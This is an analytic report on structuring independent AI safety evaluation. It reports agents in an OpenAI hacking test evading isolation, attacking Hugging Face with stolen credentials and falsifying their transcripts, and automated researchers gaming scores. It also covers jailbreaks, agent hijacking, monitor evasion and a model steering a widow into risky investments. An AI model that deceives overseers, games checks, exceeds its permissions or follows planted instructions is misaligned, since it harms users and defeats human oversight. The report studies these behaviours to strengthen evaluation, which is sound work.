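Automation also makes it practical to repeat the same test many times. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran 400 automated penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break into a computer system, in which four AI models each attacked the same deliberately insecure server 100 times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into everything it was supposed to in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and a small Qwen model in 25. Most of these models were small and all are now old, so the variation between runs is more useful than the rates, which are a poor guide to what current models can do. An evaluator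 who tested the Qwen model once would have had a 75% chance of seeing it fall short, and one who tested it five times would have had about a 24% chance of seeing it fall short every time. Earlier studies typically used between one and ten runs per model.

Erdem worked alone and collected all 400 runs within about 60 hours. Erdem cites cost figures from RapidPen, a different automated system, which succeeded against 60% of its practice targets at $0.30 to $0.60 per run. At that price, 400 runs would cost $120 to $240, less than many specialists charge for a day. An advanced model that works on a task for hours would cost far more.

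Interpreting the runs was harder than carrying them out. An earlier draft of the study reported that Claude had refused to attack 42% of the time. Erdem then read the full logs and found that the supposed refusals were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. These errors had cut short 39 of Claude's runs, and Claude fully succeeded in all its other runs. An evaluator who trusted the first analysis would have credited Claude with a safety feature that it did not show in the test. Erdem also checked the program's code and found that Claude had accidentally run with a different randomness setting from the other models.

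### Why checking becomes the bottleneck

Let h be the staff time needed to produce one possible finding, c the staff time needed to check it, and t the share of possible findings that turn out to be real. The staff time per confirmed finding is:

(h + c)/t

Automation greatly reduces h. It may barely change c, and it can lower t if the system reports many false positives. The numbers in the table are invented.

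| Method | Hours to produce a possible finding | Hours to check it | Share that are real | Staff hours per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 6 | 2 | 80% | 10 |
| Automated, few false alarms | 0.1 | 2 | 80% | 2.6 |
| Automated, more false alarms | 0.1 | 2 | 40% | 5.3 |
| Automated, mostly false alarms | 0.1 | 2 | 20% | 10.5 |

If few of the automated reports were false alarms, an organisation could confirm as many flaws as before with about a quarter of the staff. If only a fifth of the reports were real, it would need slightly more people than before and would also have to pay for the computing. A crowd of testers can also send in more reports than reviewers can judge, but a program can produce them much faster.

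Automation replaces some staff costs with computing costs. This makes an organisation more flexible, because it can buy computing for a single assessment and stop paying when the work ends. It also has fewer staff to recruit, train and retain. But most of the people it still needs must be experienced enough to recognise a false result. Such people may become even harder to find if automation removes the routine work from which junior testers learn.

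An evaluator can give some of the checking to AI too, and have people check a sample of its answers. Suppose a model sorts 70,000 messages by subject and a person checks 100 of them at random. If all 100 are correct, the true error rate is probably below about 3%, and the same would be true for seven million messages. A very small team can therefore check a general claim about a very large record.

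Rare events are much harder to check. If three of 1,300 transcripts contain something important, a random sample of 100 has about a 21% chance of including at least one of them. People can quickly check the few cases a model flags, but to find out what it missed they have to read transcripts it did not flag.

### Anthropic's auditing tools and automated researchers

Anthropic's free auditing tool, Petri, does some of the work of a human interviewer by holding adversarial conversations with a model over several turns to see whether it misbehaves. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also describes abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of user request that reliably lead a model to act out of character. A person testing by hand can hold only a few long conversations a day, so these tools could save a lot of staff time. However, Anthropic warns that evaluations like Petri are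 only proxies for how models misbehave in the real world.

In August 2026 Anthropic compared automated researchers with people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten known kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, tried it and received a score. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and could read each other's results. The agents were fixing failures rather than finding them, but evaluators also spend much of their time proposing ideas, testing them and looking at the results.

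For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates their ability because some attempts score well by luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human score is used. On deception, six researchers' proposals closed 20% of the gap to a perfect score on average, while the agents closed 82% in the main run. But according to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

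An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each researcher earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher working for eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of the machines that trained the small models. The agents were far cheaper per hour, but the total cost was similar because they worked longer and tried many more ideas. An evaluator could likewise use automation to search more thoroughly without reducing its spending.

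Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results, so people may not need to choose the method when the goal is well defined. People still had to choose the benchmarks that defined the goal. Chen and co-authors point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new or rare and no benchmark exists. Evaluators often look for such failures.

The agents also needed supervision. A monitoring system flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but thinks it may not do so with future models.

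### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that a very small team can analyse a very large record. During OpenAI's test of hacking skills, agents that should have been isolated from each other began to share an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test would score them.

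Three people carried out the outside investigation: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under a contract with METR. They planned one two-day visit to OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, so they spent six days there between the end of July and the middle of August. That is at most 18 person-days on site, about an eighth of the 143 that Ofcom estimated for testing one chatbot for one kind of harm. They also spent several days writing and revising the report elsewhere, and published it on 26 August.

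OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If the transcripts averaged only two million tokens, an illustrative figure, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them all. OpenAI's models could in principle process them in under seven minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest speed that OpenAI eventually allowed.

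The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed other agents. They searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, sorted the messages and worked out when each event happened. METR estimates that the agents used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, or more than 55 pages for each person-day on site. The investigators tried to check the work by hand, but the original messages were hard to understand without a lot of context, and the agents' reports were often confusing or left out the most important findings. The investigators say they had to rely substantially on the agents' judgement.

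The investigators describe several mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception did not detect that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search found such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, but the investigators know it missed other cases. They expect the analysis to contain further errors they have not caught.

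GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make the deception clear. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators worry that such summaries made the agents' behaviour look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than it was.

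AI did most of the work of tracing messages to their sources, but human judgement was especially useful in deciding whether the evidence was complete. After the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. They tried to find the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and the results suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered only about 30% of it. The investigators persuaded OpenAI to provide a broader set on the third visit, and the analysis agents could then trace 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions to test their reconstructed timeline.

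A larger team could have checked more of the analysis, though it could not have read the whole record either. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts but did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful reports. They also say that an investigation of this kind would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had.

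The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned repairs would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that investigating the root causes as well could take weeks or months. The case shows that three skilled people with generous access can quickly establish the main facts of a complicated incident. It is weaker evidence that three people are enough, because they found errors late and did not read all of the analysis.

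### Does automation favour small organisations?

Automation reduces the number of people needed to run tests and read transcripts, so a small evaluator that is struggling to hire can now attempt work that would once have needed dozens of people. PyRIT and Petri are free, and Erdem's 400 penetration tests needed only one researcher.

However, computing can cost a small organisation more than its staff. A hypothetical nonprofit with ten employees and a payroll of $2 million would spend another $2 million on computing if it carried out five investigations a year on the scale of METR's. The best models are the most useful for difficult analysis, and Gundlach and colleagues found that they are getting more expensive to run. A large government institute can pay such bills more easily, and a developer's in-house team can use the company's own machines.

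The Hugging Face investigation needed OpenAI's cooperation as well as money. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and later to 400 million. It also switched off safeguards that had stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from analysing material about hacking. A small organisation without a good relationship with the developer would have had to work more slowly or use a less suitable model.

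Large organisations can also make better use of a big computing budget because they have more people to check the results. In the example where each possible finding takes 2.1 hours of staff time, someone who works 1,600 hours a year can check about 760. A team of three can check about 2,300 a year and a team of 50 about 38,000. Once testing produces more possible findings than the team of three can check, extra computing only adds to their backlog.

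Automation therefore helps organisations with few staff, but often not those with little money. The advantage for small organisations is clearest when tests are cheap and have clear results, such as whether an agent broke into a practice server. When transcripts are long and hard to interpret, a small team needs someone else to pay for the computing and can check only a small part of the analysis.

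### When evaluators rely on the same models

Ten evaluation organisations that use the same model to read transcripts may all miss what that model tends to miss, even if they have different staff, funders and opinions. Adding an eleventh that uses the same model would help less than adding a fully independent one.

Different models can disagree a lot about the same material. When Mulla and colleagues asked two models to identify automated sessions on Crucible, Claude 3.7 found 580 and GPT-4o found 881. An evaluator who used only one of them would not have known that the count depended so much on the choice of model. The same risk applies when models search for ideas. In Anthropic's experiment, 98% of the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique, although the agents switched techniques on some other failures when a different one worked better.

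The risk is greater when the company under test made the model that the evaluators use. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although around 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have detected it if it had misled them. They were particularly concerned that reading about agents working together against instructions might encourage it to do the same. Research listed on Anthropic's blog found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did, which gives some reason to worry about large groups of agents in general.

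If a company's training has taught a model to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, the model may overlook it both when acting and when checking another agent's work, even if the company does not interfere with the investigation. Anthropic's experiment had a similar weakness, because Claude Opus 4.8 ran the automated researchers, approved their code and reviewed suspected cheating.

Using a second developer's model for part of the analysis would help reveal such errors, but the company under test may refuse to let a competitor's system process its secrets. An evaluator could run an openly available model on its own machines, although that model might be less capable and running it would add to the evaluator's fixed costs. The evaluator could also plant known examples of bad behaviour in the transcripts and count how many the model finds. This costs little and needs only a few people, but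 they have to think of the right examples, and the model may find every planted example and still miss a kind of misbehaviour that none of them imagined.

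## One large organisation or several smaller ones

Two organisations that split one evaluation budget can afford fewer testers in total than a single organisation could, because each needs its own security, test suites and managers. But each may find flaws that the other misses. Whether the split is worthwhile depends largely on how often separate teams miss the same flaws. Software engineers began studying this in the 1980s, when many hoped that independently written programs for aircraft or nuclear reactors would rarely contain the same errors.

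### Why separate teams miss the same flaws

If two teams each missed half of the flaws in a system, and their misses were independent, they would both miss the same quarter of the flaws. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this estimate is usually too optimistic. Their work was about programs that fail on difficult inputs, but Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, later applied the same mathematics to the search for faults in a single program, which is closer to what evaluators do.

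Let d be the difficulty of a flaw, meaning the probability that a team misses it. If two similar teams work separately, the probability that both miss that flaw is d × d. The share of all flaws that both miss is therefore the average of d², which equals:

(average d)² + variance of d

The variance measures how much flaws differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find, so in practice two similar teams both miss a flaw more often than they would if their misses were independent.

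Suppose each team misses the easier half of the flaws 10% of the time and the harder half 90% of the time. The average miss rate is 0.5, and every flaw is 0.4 above or below it, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. On average, 0.25 + 0.16, or 41%, of the flaws get past both teams, instead of the 25% that would if all flaws were equally hard to find.

This happens even though the teams never talk to each other. If one team misses a flaw, there is a 90% chance that it is a hard one, so the other team will probably miss it too. Adding similar teams only slowly reduces the share of flaws that every team misses. That share would be 37% with three teams and 17% with ten, but only 0.1% with ten teams whose misses were independent.

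Teams with different methods can do better than teams that share one. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the formula to teams that find different things difficult because their methods differ. It replaces the variance with the covariance of the two teams' difficulties, which is positive if the teams tend to struggle with the same flaws and negative if the flaws that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other.

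In the same example, suppose that the flaws one team misses 90% of the time are those the other misses only 10% of the time. Each team still misses half of all flaws, but the probability that both miss a given flaw is 0.1 × 0.9, so together they miss only 9% of flaws.

| Two teams that each miss half of the flaws | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|
| They miss exactly the same flaws | 50% |
| Similar teams, with flaws of varying difficulty | 41% |
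| Independent misses | 25% |
| Opposite strengths | 9% |

Littlewood and colleagues admit that opposite strengths may be unlikely among programs written to the same specification. They are more hopeful about fault-finding, where a manager can combine methods that suit different faults, such as running a program and studying its code. They also show that the formula still works if each fault is weighted by the failures it causes. For AI evaluators, this means a second team is most useful if it looks for dangerous flaws in a different way, even if it finds the same minor ones.

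How teams combine their results matters too. If one team's evidence is enough to establish a flaw, three similar teams in the example miss 37% of flaws. If an authority accepts a flaw only when at least two of the three report it, they miss 50%, which is no better than a single team. When one team finds a hard flaw, the other two have usually missed it and outvote that team. Evaluators should therefore publish findings that others can reproduce, so that flaws can be confirmed without a vote.

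### Twenty-seven programs that should have failed separately

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and was mostly limited to safety-critical systems, partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Airbus, for example, used two programs to control the slats and flaps on the wings of its A310.

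In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million new cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

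The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave a correct answer in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 joint failures. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same cases. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have shared fewer than one on average. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For instance, four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would always give the same result as comparing the angles. When asked which parts of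 the problem were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

Even so, a second program would have been very useful. The average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while two programs chosen at random failed together about 13 times, so when one failed, the other gave the right answer about 98% of the time. Joint failures were still dozens of times more common than engineers had hoped. If the programs had failed independently, each pair would have had fewer than one joint failure on average.

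Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misstating what it had involved. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged the experiment's limits in the original study. Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. However, the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

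The lesson for AI evaluators is that separate offices are not enough to make two teams think differently. Two organisations that hire from the same university courses and read the same papers about jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) may overlook the same dangers, even if one is in London and the other in California. The numbers apply less well to AI testing, because the programs rarely failed, whereas testers probably miss many flaws. A second team would therefore catch much less than 98% of what the first team missed.

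### N-fold inspection

A closer analogy to parallel evaluation is N-fold inspection, in which several teams separately look for faults in the same document. Johnny Martin and Wei-Tek Tsai proposed it for requirements documents, which specify what a system must do. For their 1990 pilot, they planted 99 faults in a 22-page description of a railway traffic control system. Each team of three computer engineering students had six hours to find them.

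*An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) repeated the experiment with nine teams. *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method* (Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi) reports that a single team found an average of 35.1% of the planted faults, while all nine together found 77.8%. This confirmed that extra teams can more than double the number of faults found.

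The gain was still smaller than it would have been if the teams had found faults independently. If all the faults had been equally hard to find, with each team having a 35.1% chance of detecting any given fault, nine independent teams would have found 98% of them. Eckhardt and Lee's work would lead us to expect roughly this shortfall, since the teams had similar members and used the same method, and some faults were harder to find than others.

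Kantorowitz and colleagues tried the method on two shorter documents, again with student teams of three.

| Document | Students | One team | All teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control | Final year | 35% | 78% (9 teams) |
| Costume shop | Final year | 39% | 83% (7 teams) |
| Missile launcher | Final year | 36% | 76% (8 teams) |
| Missile launcher | First year | 20% | 59% (7 teams) |
| Costume shop | First year | 23% | 62% (8 teams) |

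The results for final-year students were very similar, even though one system was a missile launcher and the other a costume shop. In one experiment, seven teams looked for 18 planted faults. No fault was found by every team, and three were missed by all of them. Giving teams 40 minutes instead of 20 made almost no difference. So the teams had stopped finding faults because they had run out of ideas, and other people's ideas were more useful than extra time.

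Kantorowitz and colleagues used the results to estimate a ceiling, the share of faults that an unlimited number of similar teams would eventually find. It was about 80% for final-year students and about 60% for first-year students. These estimates are rough, since seven final-year teams in the costume shop experiments found slightly more than 80%. A funder who keeps paying for evaluation teams with the same training will approach their ceiling, and further teams will then find few new faults. To raise the ceiling, the funder has to pay for more expertise or different methods.

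None of these experiments compared nine teams of three with one team of 27, so they do not show that several small teams beat one large team. Kantorowitz and colleagues prefer small teams because psychologists have found that groups of two or three are the most efficient and that only a few people take an active part in a large meeting. But a large organisation can also divide its staff into groups of three. In Porter and colleagues' experiment on code inspection, a second team made no statistically significant difference, perhaps because a short program leaves less room for different ideas than a description of a whole railway system.

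### What four groups found in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Several outside groups tested it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describe the groups' work.

| Testers | Task and access | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 16 red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety | Obtain dangerous biological information through an early version of the product | 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk |
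| FAR.AI, a research nonprofit | 40 hours over two weeks on the biological safeguards | Three attacks that got past some defences but not all |
| AISI (UK) | Four rounds on the biological safeguards, with access to internal policies and the monitors' reasoning | Seven universal attacks that worked on early versions |
| CAISI (US) | Early access, then security testing of the released product | Two new flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session |

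Each group produced something the others apparently did not. The biologists could judge whether an answer would help somebody make a weapon. OpenAI fixed the problems behind the biologists' 16 most serious submissions or judged the content acceptable on review. FAR.AI warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, so an attacker who defeated the monitor might defeat the whole system. It still considered ChatGPT Agent more resistant than other models it had tested comparably.

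AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work for many forbidden requests. It found some by hand and others with automated attacks. It also found mistakes in the product's configuration that let harmful content go in or out without triggering moderation. From May to August, AISI's staff met OpenAI's about once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports about ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened its defences after each round, and AISI then attacked the new version.

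CAISI's team found two conventional security flaws, but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in, say, a web page take control of an AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

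These results give some support for having several evaluators, but they are not a fair test of separate organisations. OpenAI gave the groups different tasks, access and amounts of time, so their findings would have differed even if they had all thought alike. A single organisation with a biology team and a security team might have found the same flaws. OpenAI also describes the attacks only in outline, so outsiders cannot count how many weaknesses more than one group found. That overlap might have helped them estimate how many weaknesses remained undiscovered.

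CAISI's attack is also a good argument for putting different specialists in one organisation. The team included experts in both cybersecurity and AI agents. A cybersecurity firm working alone might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and a group that studied only agents might never have found them.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies switched off some filters that would have interfered with the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. All the models are now old, so the exercise is mainly useful for what it shows about having different testers.

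Anthropic used Claude to hold more than 1,000 long simulated conversations with each model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, such as requests about making bombs or buying nuclear materials, when their instructions encouraged it. In one case, GPT-4.1 recommended very risky investments for a retired widow so that a financial firm could collect higher fees. OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Every model except o3 was somewhat sycophantic, and all of them sometimes encouraged a simulated user's apparent delusions.

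OpenAI tested Claude in the same period. OpenAI (2025) presented the exercise as a way to keep testing each company's models against new and challenging scenarios. Anthropic's researchers said OpenAI's results gave them new evidence about Claude's robustness and instruction following. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models. Agreement between teams with different tools and rival commercial interests is stronger evidence than a claim by either company alone.

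Bowman and colleagues argue that designing such scenarios involves too many choices for any single research team to explore. One of their results supports this. In the long simulated conversations, o3 was more resistant to misuse than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and about as cautious as Claude Sonnet 4. They then used another automated investigator, which made many short attempts without a list of scenarios to follow, and found that o3 was no better than the Claude models. One company got two different results about o3 by changing its method, so an evaluator may not need another organisation to get a second opinion.

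The exercise also shows that every new evaluator has to learn how to use a model properly, and that its results may be wrong until it does. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude. The software did not work with OpenAI's o3-pro, so Anthropic left that model out, and it made other OpenAI models use tools in an unusual way. This is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. The Claude models did much better in a test of secret sabotage, but most of that difference probably also came from Anthropic's software.

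Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They think publishing tests for others to use may be more practical on a large scale. This would take less work, but organisations that all use the same published tests would tend to miss the same flaws.

### The same budget spent in different ways

A calculation with invented numbers shows how fixed costs favour one large organisation while shared blind spots favour several smaller ones. A funder has $30 million a year. Each organisation has a fixed cost of $6 million, and each tester costs $0.4 million. An organisation's methods can find at most 70% of all flaws, however many testers it employs. Each tester has a 0.05 probability of finding any given flaw within that 70%.

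If an organisation has n testers, the share of flaws it finds is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.95^n)

A single organisation has $24 million left after its fixed cost, enough to pay for 60 testers. They find 95% of the flaws within the organisation's reach, or 67% of all flaws. Hiring more testers would achieve very little, because the organisation can find at most 70% of all flaws.

Two organisations have $18 million left between them, which pays for 45 testers, or 22.5 each. Each organisation finds about 48% of all flaws, much less than the single organisation would. But if each one's reach is independent of the other's, the probability that both miss a flaw is 0.52 × 0.52, or 27%, so together they find about 73%.

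Three organisations can afford only ten testers each, and together they find 63%. The third organisation's fixed cost uses money that could have paid for 15 more testers, and its new ideas do not make up for losing them.

| Arrangement | Testers | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | 60 | 67% |
| Two with different methods | 45 | 73% |
| Three with different methods | 30 | 63% |
| Two with the same methods | 45 | 63% |
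| Three with different methods and a shared platform | 49 | 78% |

If two organisations use the same methods, the funder pays twice for the same reach and they find only 63%. The best result in the table is 78%, from three organisations that share a $6 million platform and each spend $1.5 million on their own needs. Together they can afford about 49 testers.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It assumes that organisations have different methods and do not share a platform.

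| Change | One organisation | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 73% | 63% |
| Methods reach 50% of flaws | 48% | 57% | 49% |
| Methods reach 90% of flaws | 86% | 85% | 74% |
| A tester's probability is 0.02 | 49% | 45% | 34% |
| A tester's probability is 0.10 | 70% | 87% | 84% |
| Fixed cost of $3 million each | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Fixed cost of $10 million each | 65% | 55% | 0% |
| Total budget of $15 million | 48% | 23% | Not affordable |
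| Total budget of $60 million | 70% | 89% | 93% |

A single organisation does best when money is short, fixed costs are high or each flaw takes a lot of work to find. It also does slightly better than two when its methods already reach nearly everything. With a larger budget, it soon reaches the limit of its methods, and most of the extra money is wasted. In this example, doubling the budget improves the result by only three percentage points for a single organisation, compared with 30 points for three organisations.

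The two organisations do not need to be completely independent. Under the original assumptions, each can reach 70% of the flaws that the other can reach. Two organisations remain better than one until that overlap rises to about 89%, so a funder could tolerate some shared training and ideas. But Knight and Leveson's programmers had no contact with each other and still made many of the same mistakes, so it would be unwise to assume that the overlap between any two evaluators is below 89%.

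The calculation assumes that one large organisation has only one set of methods. If it could divide its 60 testers into two groups whose methods differed as much as those of separate organisations, they would find 80% of the flaws. Three such groups would find 83%, more than any arrangement in the first table. The strongest reason to fund separate organisations is therefore that one organisation may not be able to keep its teams' methods different. Managers hire people they agree with, staff copy methods that have worked before, and a standard report format can lead testers to think alike. A director could resist this by giving each team its own leader and forbidding the teams to share ideas until they have finished.

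A shared platform carries a similar risk. If it led all three organisations to adopt the same methods, they would find only 64%, less than the single organisation. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses a related problem, where debugging makes separate versions of a program more reliable but may also make them less diverse. Sharing computers, security and software for running tests seems fairly safe, but sharing the tests themselves, or the model that reads the transcripts, would remove more of the differences the funder is paying for.

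The calculation also treats every flaw as equally important and leaves out the work that evaluations require of the developer. AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 required special versions of the system and frequent meetings with OpenAI's technical staff. A developer that did this for three evaluators would need more staff and might give each evaluator less attention.

### Comparing developers

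Finding flaws is only part of an evaluator's work. Governments and the public may also want to know which developer is taking the greatest risks, and a single evaluator can compare developers more fairly than several can.

Suppose one developer's model has 100 flaws and another's has 150. One evaluator finds 48 flaws in the first model (48%), and another, less effective evaluator finds 45 in the second (30%). The second model looks slightly safer, although it has 50% more flaws. If either evaluator had tested both models, it would probably have ranked them correctly, even though it would still have missed most of the flaws.

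METR's risk report of May 2026 is the best example of one organisation assessing several developers. METR collected incidents of agents misbehaving from public reports, private disclosures by companies and its own tests. It then plotted them all on one chart by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had tried to hide this. If Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each hired a different evaluator, readers could not have assumed that the ratings were comparable.

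METR concluded that agents often deceived users or overstepped their limits when a task was hard, usually to complete the task or appear to have done so. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. Such general conclusions are more convincing when they cover four companies rather than one.

METR also argues that an evaluator should assess a whole company at regular intervals instead of testing a single model at its public release. Regular assessments could catch the pre-release dangers that worry Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and they suit a long-lived organisation that can draw on its earlier findings. However, METR did not examine every company in equal depth. A researcher spent three weeks attacking monitoring systems from the inside, but only at Anthropic.

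A single evaluator also means fewer people know developers' secrets. If, for illustration, each evaluator independently had a 5% chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 14% with three evaluators. The real difference may be smaller, because a large organisation has more staff who could make a mistake and is a more attractive target, though it can also afford better protection. The material can be very sensitive. For example, OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models without certain safeguards, and developers would understandably hesitate to give these to many small groups.

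A single organisation can apply one standard, so a developer knows what it must do to pass and a government does not have to choose between two reports that define a serious flaw differently. Several evaluators could also agree on a common standard, but they would need time to negotiate it and someone to settle disputes about what it means.

### When the only evaluator is wrong

The same uniformity makes a single evaluator's mistakes more harmful. If its standard leaves out a danger, nobody else has the access needed to notice. METR, for instance, gave little weight in its risk report to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and to benchmarks of whether models tend to misbehave, which is reasonable because a model may act differently in a contrived test. But Bowman and colleagues rely heavily on simulated conversations, and learned from them that several models would help with serious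 crimes. If either group were the only evaluator, developers would hear much less about whatever it discounted.

A company that knows exactly how its only evaluator works may fix the behaviour its tests measure and leave related problems alone, without intending to deceive anyone. A second evaluator with different private tests would be more likely to notice those problems.

A single evaluator is easier to capture, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it should be checking. Its staff may hope to work for a developer, its managers may fear losing access to the developer's models, or a minister may want good news about an important industry. With several evaluators, a company or minister would have to influence all of them to suppress a finding, although evaluators that compete for clients may be lenient to attract them.

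Splitting the work among several organisations does not reduce the average amount of testing lost to capture, serious errors or budget cuts, but it makes a complete loss less likely. Suppose that each organisation has a 10% chance each year that one of these problems makes its work useless. With a single organisation, the public then has a 10% chance each year of having no reliable outside testing. With three equally large organisations whose problems are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 27%, but the chance that all three fail in the same year is only 0.1%.

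Several smaller organisations may not be independent of one another. Three evaluators that all depend on one government could lose their funding in the same budget, just as a single order halved the Pentagon's testing office. Three nonprofits with the same main donor would face a similar risk, and all three could lose access to models at once if the leading developers stopped cooperating. To get most of the protection that having several organisations can offer, a funder would have to encourage ones with different sources of money and different legal rights to see the models, as well as different methods.

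## How payment and competition affect what evaluators report

An evaluator can find a serious flaw and leave it out of its report, or describe it so mildly that nobody acts on it. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defined the quality of a financial audit as the probability that an auditor both discovers a problem in a client's accounting system and reports it. In a hypothetical case, a skilled evaluator finds 80% of serious flaws but reports only half of them, while a less skilled one finds 50% and reports 90% of them. The skilled evaluator then publicly reports 40% of all serious flaws, and the less skilled one 45%. Funding more evaluators may increase the share of flaws that somebody finds, but it can also give each evaluator a stronger reason to please the developers.

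### Why a large auditor has more to lose

DeAngelo argued that large auditors should be more honest than small ones. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. An auditor's costs fall after the first year because it has learned how the client works. Auditors therefore bid less than their first-year costs to win a client and make up the loss from later fees. A client can threaten to change auditors, which would take away these future profits, unless the auditor hides a fault. But an auditor caught hiding a fault may lose its other clients too, and a large auditor has more of them to lose.

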